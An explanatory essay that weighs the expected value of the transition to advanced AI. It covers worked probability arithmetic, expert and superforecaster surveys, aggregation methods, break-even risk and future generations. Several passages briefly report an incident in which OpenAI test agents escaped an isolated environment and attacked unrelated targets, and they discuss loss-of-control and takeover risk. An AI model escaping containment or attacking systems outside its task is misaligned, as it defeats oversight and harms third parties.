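# The expected value of the transition to advanced AI when outcomes range from very good to catastrophic

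## What does the expected value of the AI transition measure?

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed humans at most cognitive work, along with the immediate consequences. Researchers take seriously outcomes ranging from cures for most diseases to human extinction. The expected value of the transition combines these outcomes into one number by multiplying the value of each by its probability and adding the results. This number is easy to misread because an expected value near zero could describe a technology with little effect or one that might end civilisation.

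### Where the gains and the dangers come from

Science and industry have never moved faster than people could have ideas and carry them out. An AI system that could do a researcher's job would loosen that limit, because anyone with enough computer chips could run more copies of it. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, collects estimates of how many such workers could run at once, ranging from thousands to hundreds of millions. Some researchers think this could produce a century of progress in a decade, though shortages of chips or energy, or slow physical work, might keep progress well below that pace.

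The gains are easiest to picture in medicine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost, and therapies that return old people to youthful health. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) treats ageing itself as the disease to cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a stake in the answer, and his timeline deserves less trust than his broader claim that AI could cure these diseases. For wealth, the economist Charles Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, a deliberately generous figure compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. Incomes double in about 35 years at 2% growth and in about seven years at 10%.

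Loss of control is one of several ways the worst outcomes could come about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for this. Later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from what should have been an isolated environment and attacked targets unrelated to their task. The incident fell far short of that definition, but it gives some idea of how loss of control might start.

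Another risk is misuse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A further risk is that a small group seizes power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. A small group with a vast AI workforce would depend on them much less, and 80,000 Hours thinks such a group could take power and keep it. Better engineering does not remove this danger, because an obedient system is as useful to a dictator as to anyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that aligning AI systems, which roughly means getting them to pursue the goals their makers intend, deals with only one of several catastrophic risks.

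An event of any of these kinds is an existential catastrophe if it leads to human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential for a good future. A terrible pandemic would therefore not count if the world recovered from it.

The gains and dangers of advanced AI come from the same capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that writes working software can also help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. The same was true of older technologies such as nuclear physics, which produced both reactors and bombs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) compares advanced AI to 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in one country around 2027. A security adviser would want to know whether they were hostile, whether they would work for terrorists, and whether a dictator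 owned them. Amodei also expects the same capabilities to create a "hugely better world" if humanity gets through the danger.

Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that great gains and extinction are correlated, however likely each may be, because AI seems most likely to pose existential risk in the same state of the world where it raises living standards most. An AI too weak to transform medicine is probably too weak to overthrow a government. The correlation is imperfect, though. An AI that was good only at biotechnology could help someone build a pathogen without bringing general abundance, and a narrow tool for predicting protein shapes can speed up drug research without creating any risk of an AI takeover.

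### The terms

An outcome is one way the transition could turn out, described in as much detail as the purpose requires. Two outcomes, good and catastrophic, are enough to show the arithmetic, but they leave out many others, such as a rich world with mass unemployment or a free world that AI barely changes.

A probability here is a degree of belief. There is no record of earlier AI transitions from which to count how many went wrong, so someone who gives a 20% chance that this one will go wrong is stating how confident they are. Two careful people can give different figures without either having miscounted.

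The value scale assigns each outcome a number so that equal differences between numbers represent equal improvements. Building one requires deciding whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal view, which also considers people who may or may not come to exist. The choice greatly affects how bad extinction is on the scale. In Jones's calculations, a certainty that 10% of the population dies is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each individual runs the same risk either way. Jones concedes that many people instinctively reject this equivalence. On the impersonal view, one reason to reject it is that the 90% who survive in the first case can have descendants, which extinction would prevent.

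Every scale also needs a zero point, which can be placed wherever is convenient. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, put zero at different temperatures but measure the same thing. Jones puts zero at death and calls this "a free normalization".

The baseline is the course of events we compare the transition with, such as never building advanced AI or building it later. Bostrom argues that the baseline is risky too. Without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), about 170,000 people would continue to die every day, and humanity would still face other existential risks, which he expects to grow as new technologies arrive. People who reject his conclusions about how much risk to accept can still agree that the baseline's deaths and risks should be counted in the same way as the transition's.

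The last term, spread, is how far apart the possible outcomes are in value. One can measure it by the gap between the good outcome and the bad one, or by the standard deviation, which also accounts for their probabilities.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration. They come from no forecast, and the 20% is not an estimate of anything. Let a world without advanced AI be worth 0, a good transition +100, and a catastrophe −400. Let the probability of catastrophe be 20%, which leaves 80% for the good transition. Then:

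Expected value = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−400) = 80 − 80 = 0

For the standard deviation, one takes each outcome's distance from the average, squares it, weights the squares by probability, and takes the square root of the sum. The average here is 0, so the distances are 100 and 400:

Standard deviation = √(0.8 × 100² + 0.2 × 400²) = √(8,000 + 32,000) = √40,000 = 200

An ordinary technology, such as a new pesticide, might raise harvests or poison rivers. If these outcomes are worth +10 and −10 at even odds, the expected value is again 0, and the standard deviation is 10. Someone who saw only the two averages would conclude that the pesticide and the AI transition were equally unimportant, even though the stakes of the AI transition are twenty times larger.

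The standard deviation is also incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the extreme outcome is good or bad. If we reverse the signs in the AI example, there is an 80% chance of losing 100 and a 20% chance of gaining 400. The average is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 200, but the unlikely, extreme outcome is now a large gain instead of a large loss. It therefore helps to look at the outcomes themselves as well as these two numbers.

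| Prospect | Outcomes and probabilities | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transition | +100 (80%), −400 (20%) | 0 | 200 |
| Ordinary technology | +10 (50%), −10 (50%) | 0 | 10 |
| AI transition with signs reversed | −100 (80%), +400 (20%) | 0 | 200 |
| AI transition, with an even chance that AI stays weak | 0 (50%), +100 (40%), −400 (10%) | 0 | about 141 |

The bottom row is a simple example of Jones's correlation. Suppose there is an even chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to do much good or harm, leaving the world as it would have been anyway. The probabilities of triumph and catastrophe both halve, so the spread of outcomes shrinks but the average stays the same. Doubting how capable AI will become therefore doesn't, by itself, make someone optimistic or pessimistic about the transition.

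Only the difference between the transition's expected value and the value of the world without advanced AI shows whether the transition is worthwhile, and moving the zero point does not change that difference. Adding 400 to every outcome puts zero at the catastrophe, similar to Jones's choice. Catastrophe is then worth 0, the world without advanced AI 400, and a good transition 500. The expected value of the transition becomes 0.8 × 500 = 400, but the world without advanced AI is also worth 400, so the difference is still 0.

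Moving the baseline does change the verdict. Suppose the person who assigned 0 to the world without AI on the original scale was picturing a quiet continuation of the present. They then decide that this world has a 5% chance of its own catastrophe, also worth −400. The baseline falls to −20, so a transition worth 0 is now 20 better than the alternative, even though nothing about AI has changed.

An expected value is also a poor forecast. The transition in the example has an expected value of 0, but it will end at either +100 or −400. It happens only once, so good and bad luck cannot even out over repeated trials. The average is still useful because it weights every outcome by its probability, so neither a frightening outcome nor a likely one gets all the attention. Someone facing a single irreversible gamble might want to give the worst case extra weight, and the formula does not show that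 this is a mistake. 80,000 Hours relies on expected value to argue that more people should work on AI risk, but it does not treat expected value as the only framework and advises tempering the estimates with common sense.

### Three separate questions

People who argue over whether AI is "worth the risk" are often answering different questions.

One question is whether the transition is good in expectation, meaning better on average than the baseline. The question concerns humanity as a whole, and in its simplest form it is a choice between building advanced AI now and never building it. In the worked example, the two options have the same expected value.

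Whether a particular person, company or state should speed up the transition is a separate question. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% at the current pace. The expected value is then 90 − 40 = 50. Now suppose a government spends heavily on AI, its rivals respond, everyone takes less care, and the probability rises to 15%. The expected value falls to 85 − 60 = 25. The transition is still better than no AI, but the government's spending has halved its expected value. Amodei takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits, that building it too fast is reckless, and that companies must slow down.

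The example leaves out the benefits of haste. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in each year of delay, and earlier success might save a good share of them. Amodei also worries that holding back could put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. *Against racing to AGI* argues against haste, assuming that a state in a race puts being first ahead of reducing risk. If that assumption is right, racing raises the risk of catastrophe. The assumption may not always hold, since a state with a secure lead could use that lead to work on safety, but a state in a close race would find that hard to do. Jones notes that waiting may be better than both alternatives, in which case it would be best to delay using AI while the risk can still fall, and to ask whether the gamble is acceptable only once it cannot fall further.

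The best choice for an actor may also differ from the best choice for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. This is plausible, because a founder who counts only his own life treats everyone's death as no worse than his own, while he might receive an unusually large share of the benefits.

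Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, criticizes people for treating AI as a dice throw with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how developers train and test their systems and how societies govern them. If he is even partly right, improving the odds still matters when the expected value is 0, because the benefit depends on the 500-point gap between the good outcome and the catastrophe, not on the average. Jones, whose models concern how much risk to accept, told Stanford GSB Insights in *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise* (2024) that any investments in reducing the risk "are really valuable". Amodei also claims that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. The value of that extra time depends on how many percentage points the chance would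 fall.

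## How likely do experts and forecasters think the best and worst outcomes are?

The probabilities in an expected-value calculation for AI are matters of judgement, and AI researchers and forecasters have given many estimates. Most researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm, but about half of those who do also see at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Forecasters with strong track records in other fields give much lower probabilities of catastrophe, and months of debate between the groups have not resolved the disagreement.

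### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. One question is about the long-run effect on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

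In the 2016 round, which had 352 respondents, the median probabilities were higher for good outcomes than for bad ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports medians of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately, so together they need not match any one respondent's answers.

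*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey of machine learning researchers, conducted in 2019. The median probability they gave to the extremely bad outcome was 2%, but the mean was 7%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The paper suggests that the 11% of respondents who put no probability on a neutral or bad outcome may have been overconfident.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. 68% of them thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

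AI Impacts fielded the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

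In 2023, the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. The mean is probably the better guide to how far opinion moved, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or higher. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or higher, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question.

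The higher estimates in the 2024 distribution affect the average more than the lower ones. About 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%, and their answers alone contribute at least 6.5 percentage points to the mean of about 18%.

There is no consensus for slowing down AI development. Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it continued at the current pace. About 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In another study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10%, since people can take a risk seriously while worrying more about the misinformation they see every day.

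### Forecasters and the gap that discussion did not close

Researchers who build AI know the technology, but few have practice in assigning probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has therefore put similar questions to superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2022 it brought them together with specialists in a tournament on threats to humanity. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, says that the specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any source, at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%.

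Participants in the tournament also estimated the risk of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. Participants exchanged arguments in teams for months, but their estimates remained about as far apart as at the start.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds. Neither group's forecast moved much, and they estimated that the answer to even one of the best questions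 would close only about a twentieth of the gap. The gap also stayed very large when the organisers asked about somewhat milder disasters, so it isn't mainly a disagreement about how hard it would be to kill everyone.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, alongside a sample of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe on the same scale as in the tournament. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds the experts' answers when asked to assume slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

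| Median chance that AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

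The superforecasters' figure for 2100 hardly changed in four years, but their figure for 2030 rose tenfold. The experts' long-run figure fell by more than half, but we can't conclude much from that fall because the 2026 panel draws on a much wider range of occupations than the tournament did.

The last two rows fit Jones's claim that great gains and great dangers arrive together, since the experts think catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely in the rapid world as in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that this is partly because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

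Bad outcomes include political harms as well as deaths. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. If the new regimes proved impossible to remove, this could be the start of an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

Fewer forecasts cover the best outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale measures how much a technology changes the world, whether for better or worse. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which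 leaves 30% for level 7 and below. Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42% of the public.

### The case for a narrower range

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the most extreme of these numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades and stayed under human control. Developers have to turn a new AI method into a useful product, and then firms, hospitals and courts have to reorganise their work around it. Each step can happen only so fast. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out for steam.

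If this is right, both ends of the distribution become less likely. There would be no century of progress in a decade, and institutions would have time to notice failures and fix them. Similarly, in the last row of the earlier worked example's table, an even chance that AI stays weak cut the standard deviation from 200 to about 141. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will be unimportant. They compare it to electricity, which is at level 8 on Silver's scale. On average, the panel gave a 65% chance that AI will be at level 8 or below, where a normal technology could be, and a 35% chance that it will be above.

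The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies better to its benefits than to its dangers. A hospital needs trials, staff training and legal approval before it can rely on an AI system, but someone who wants to attack a hospital with AI needs none of these. The OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so the harm came before ordinary adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nothing irreversible happened and that ordinary defences can improve after such incidents. That is fair in this case, but it does not show that every future failure will leave time for repairs. If benefits spread slowly while some harms spread fast, the range of outcomes becomes narrower but also skewed towards the bad ones.

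### How far to trust the numbers

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts gave 18 of those risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by the same year at 0.3%. The two results are compatible because the first study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the institute's threshold was around 800 million deaths. Likewise, AI Impacts' question had no end date and included disempowerment without mass death, so its median of 10% ought to be higher than the 2026 panel's 5%.

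Other differences are harder to justify. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but gave the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2098, although the two events sound nearly the same. The public's estimates are even less consistent. Their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers changed how they asked for it.

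The professional researchers' answers about extinction were steadier. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 respondents answered four differently worded questions about outcomes of that kind, with a median of 5% on most of them and 10% on one. This is decent evidence that the figure was not just a result of how the questions were worded, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

Even experienced forecasters can report the wrong quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ because a forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel would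 choose the rapid scenario and still believe that those people would be wrong.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of about 50% to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question among the audience of a debate on AI risk at Harvard, before the event began. Among 59 attendees of a 2026 summit for leaders in existential-risk research, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Neither group is a random sample, and nor are the former and current laboratory staff who have recently given alarming figures on camera. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on those interviews, notes that the organisers found people through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

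AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who published at the chosen venues, but nine out of ten did not reply. If the missing 90% would have given an average of 5%, the mean across everyone invited would be 0.1 × 18.3 + 0.9 × 5, or about 6.3%, a third of the published figure. Nobody knows whether the missing answers would be lower. Researchers who are worried about AI's future may be more likely to respond, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, towards people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

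Selection may also explain some of the gap between specialists and superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists in the 2022 tournament had attended meetups of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement may have shaped the specialists' views, or people who already thought the risk was high may have sought out others who agreed.

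The lack of a track record is a more serious problem, because better sampling can't fix it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and prices, which are numerous and resolve within a few years. An AI catastrophe will happen once or not at all. Suppose an optimist gives it a 2% chance this century and a pessimist gives it 20%. If the century passes safely, the optimist will have assigned 98% to that outcome and the pessimist 80%, a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, which is weak evidence about which of them judged the risk better.

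The panel's near-term forecasts about AI give an indirect check on its long-term ones, and one of them already looks too low. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI systems would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, more than seven months of the year remained. One question is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that the panel underestimates catastrophe, but it gives some reason to put more weight on the panel's rapid scenario, in which both the gains and the dangers are larger.

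### How to combine estimates that disagree

An expected-value calculation needs a single probability of catastrophe, so someone has to combine the experts' estimates. The method they use can matter as much as the choice of experts. For example, five hypothetical estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% have a median of 5% but a mean of about 13%.

- The median is the middle estimate, 5%.
- The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, 66.1 ÷ 5, or about 13.2%.
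- The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product. The product of 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 is 250, and its fifth root is about 3.0%.

The methods are sensitive to different people's estimates. If the most worried person moves from 50% to 90%, the arithmetic mean rises to 21.2%, while the geometric mean rises only from 3.0% to 3.4%. If the least worried person moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean drops to 1.2%. The median stays at 5% in both cases. Forecasters who prefer the geometric mean usually apply it to odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) so that the combined probabilities of catastrophe and safety add up to 100%. With the original estimates, this gives about 3.5%.

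Whether to average the estimates arithmetically or take the geometric mean of their odds depends on what they represent. If they describe five equally plausible accounts of how dangerous AI is, and only one can be true, the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. In the same way, the chance of rolling a six with one of five loaded dice picked at random is the average of the five dice's chances. If the estimates come from five people who each have different evidence, the geometric mean of the odds can do better because it gives weight to strong evidence in either direction. Real panels combine both situations. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across all the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

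Using the mean instead of the median can change a decision. On the earlier scale of +100 for a good transition and −400 for a catastrophe, AI Impacts' median of 10% gives an expected value of 50. The same survey's mean of 18.3% gives 81.7 − 73.2 = 8.5, only slightly better than a world without advanced AI.

In the essay *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates argues that the spread of estimates should change how we think about the risk. Bates starts from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six conditions to hold. Bates draws a probability for each condition from the whole range of answers people give, multiplies the six together, and repeats this many times with new draws. The usual method multiplies a single best guess for each condition. Most of Bates's simulated worlds have a low risk and a few have a very high one, with a central estimate of under 2%.

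A smaller version with three conditions shows why. Suppose the true probability of each condition is either 10% or 90%, and we have no idea which. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Conditions that are at 90% | Share of worlds | Chance of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |

Half of these worlds have a risk below 1%, and the geometric mean across all eight is 2.7%. A low value for even one condition lowers the whole product, so most combinations look fairly safe.

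An expected-value calculation, however, should use the arithmetic mean, 12.5%, rather than 2.7%, because we don't know which of the eight worlds we live in. The usual method gives the same 12.5% with a best guess of 50% for each condition (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). As long as the conditions are independent, uncertainty about their probabilities changes the shape of the distribution but not its average. If those probabilities tend to be high or low together, the average rises. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, sets all three to 90% or all three to 10%, with even odds. The chance of catastrophe is then either 72.9% or 0.1%, which averages 36.5%.

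Bates makes a stronger case about how to respond to the skew. In the eight-world example, the most dangerous world contributes 73% of the total risk. A reliable test for whether we live in that world would let humanity hold back only if we do, so research that distinguishes dangerous worlds from safe ones could be very valuable even to someone who thinks we are probably safe.

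## Why do reasonable assumptions give opposite verdicts?

Two people can calculate the expected value of the transition to advanced AI in the same way and still reach opposite conclusions. Whether the result is positive or negative depends on the probability of catastrophe and on the values they assign to a good transition, a catastrophe and the baseline. A modest change in any of these can reverse the result, and people disagree about all of them by more than that.

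### The break-even probability

Let g be the value of a good transition, b the value of a catastrophe, W the value of the baseline and p the probability of catastrophe. Then:

Expected value = (1 − p) × g + p × b = g − p × (g − b)

The transition beats the baseline when this is greater than W. Rearranging gives:

p < (g − W) / (g − b)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. Its numerator is the gain from success over the baseline, and its denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. In the running example, g is 100, b is −400 and W is 0, so the break-even probability is 100/500, or 20%. The gamble offers a gain of 100 against a loss of 400, so it is worth taking only if success is more than four times as likely as catastrophe.

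Each additional percentage point of risk lowers the expected value by 5 points. The expected value is +25 at a 15% risk and −25 at a 25% risk. Both risks are well within the range of AI researchers' estimates, so two researchers could agree on the value of each outcome and still disagree about whether humanity should go ahead.

They could also agree on the risk and disagree about the values. The last column below gives the transition's advantage over the baseline for people who all put the risk at 15%.

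| Assumption | g | b | W | Break-even probability | Advantage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | −400 | 0 | 20% | +25 |
| Worse catastrophe | 100 | −900 | 0 | 10% | −50 |
| Worse baseline | 100 | −400 | −50 | 30% | +75 |
| Better baseline | 100 | −400 | +50 | 10% | −25 |

A larger gain, by contrast, raises the break-even probability. Doubling g to 200 raises it from 20% to 33%, and it approaches 100% as g grows without limit.

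The formula assumes that the baseline lies between success and catastrophe. For someone sure that humanity will destroy itself without advanced AI, the baseline is no better than catastrophe, and even a small chance of success makes the transition worth the risk. Few people are that pessimistic, but milder pessimism about the baseline explains much of the disagreement.

### What would happen without the transition

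A baseline of −50 corresponds to a 12.5% chance of catastrophe in a world without advanced AI. Each percentage point of that risk raises the break-even probability by 0.8 points, assuming a successful transition removes the risk. If war or engineered pandemics remained just as likely afterwards, g would fall too, and the break-even probability would rise less. A baseline of +50 suits someone who expects ordinary medicine and economic growth to deliver half the benefits of advanced AI anyway.

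Bostrom objects to the comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe. He prefers to compare it to a dangerous heart operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease will probably do so before long. The analogy fits individuals, who will all die without some great advance in medicine. It fits humanity less well, because a species doesn't naturally die out within a few decades.

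The answer also depends on whether the alternative is never building advanced AI or building it later. If the alternative is never building it, the acceptable risk can be very high. If a successful launch gives the people now alive 1,400 more years on average, and never launching gives them 40, the break-even probability of catastrophe is (1,400 − 40)/1,400, or about 97%. This calculation leaves out later generations and any benefit from waiting.

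The same launch can look reckless when compared with building AI later. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a catastrophe −400, the risk of catastrophe is 15% today, and ten years of safety research would cut it to 10%. Launching today has an expected value of 25, which beats never building AI at 0. Launching in ten years is worth 50, minus whatever is lost by waiting. If that loss is 5, launching later is worth 45, and launching today is better only if today's risk is below 55/500, or 11%. A 15% risk is then too high, even though the estimates of the risk and of how bad a catastrophe would be haven't changed.

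Some disputes that appear to be about whether to build AI are therefore about when to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI. As Bostrom notes, their proposed treaty has no end date, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

The harm from waiting is also uncertain. Bostrom suggests that AI systems just short of superintelligence could make the waiting period more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by raising the stakes between rival states enough to start a war. Delay would do much less harm if effective treatments for ageing arrived before superintelligence, because most people alive today could then survive until a safer launch.

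A single company faces yet another baseline, because if it stops, its rivals may build AI anyway. The company may therefore proceed with a project that it thinks humanity as a whole should postpone. This reasoning can be sincere, but it is also convenient for the company, and it is sound only if the company would build AI more safely than its rivals and would not make them hurry.

### Counting future generations

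On the impersonal view, how bad extinction would be depends on how many people could otherwise come to exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this number for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold about 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run minds like ours, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

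Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible, even though the argument seems to favor speed. He wrote that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

How long a delay is justified to reduce risk depends on how long the future could last. Suppose a settled universe would produce the same amount of value each year for a billion years. Raising the probability of reaching that future by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years of value. Each year of delay loses at most one year of value, so that increase would justify a delay of 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the future could be longer still, which would justify an even longer delay. Similarly, a one-year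 pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The result depends on valuing distant years almost as much as near ones. Bostrom thinks his conclusion holds under some discounting of the future, but a constant annual rate would greatly shorten the acceptable delay. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, the entire future is worth about 100 years at today's value. One percent of that is about one year, so the acceptable delay falls from 10 million years to about one. Many utilitarians reject such discounting because they see no reason why a person's suffering should matter less if it happens later.

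Placing an enormous value on the long-term future doesn't always favour caution about AI. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a civilisation that never leaves Earth is worth 100, and one that settles the stars is worth 1,000,000. If space settlement requires advanced AI, and the alternative is to give it up for ever, the break-even risk of extinction is 999,900/1,000,000, or 99.99%. If the alternative is to wait until the risk has fallen to 5%, the baseline is worth 950,000 and the break-even risk is 5%. Someone who counts future generations may therefore prefer almost any gamble on advanced AI to a permanent ban, but still favour a pause of a few decades if it would make AI safer.

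People who count only the living weigh delay against extinction risk differently. Bostrom calculated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, which he considered comparable in badness to world poverty, hunger and disease. Delay matters a lot on this view, because people alive now might die before the benefits arrive. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a disagreement between philosophers who think extinction is bad because future welfare would be lost and those who think humanity's existence also has value of its own. Someone who holds the second view could think extinction terrible without counting potential lives around distant stars.

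Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, and called this a weak assumption because people commonly think that most current lives are. The Sentience Institute thinks this assumption needs defending, because the case for prioritizing extinction risk depends on human survival and expansion being highly positive in expectation. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus disputes that the long-term future has positive value on average. If the average is negative, the huge number of future lives is a reason against survival.

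### Futures worse than extinction

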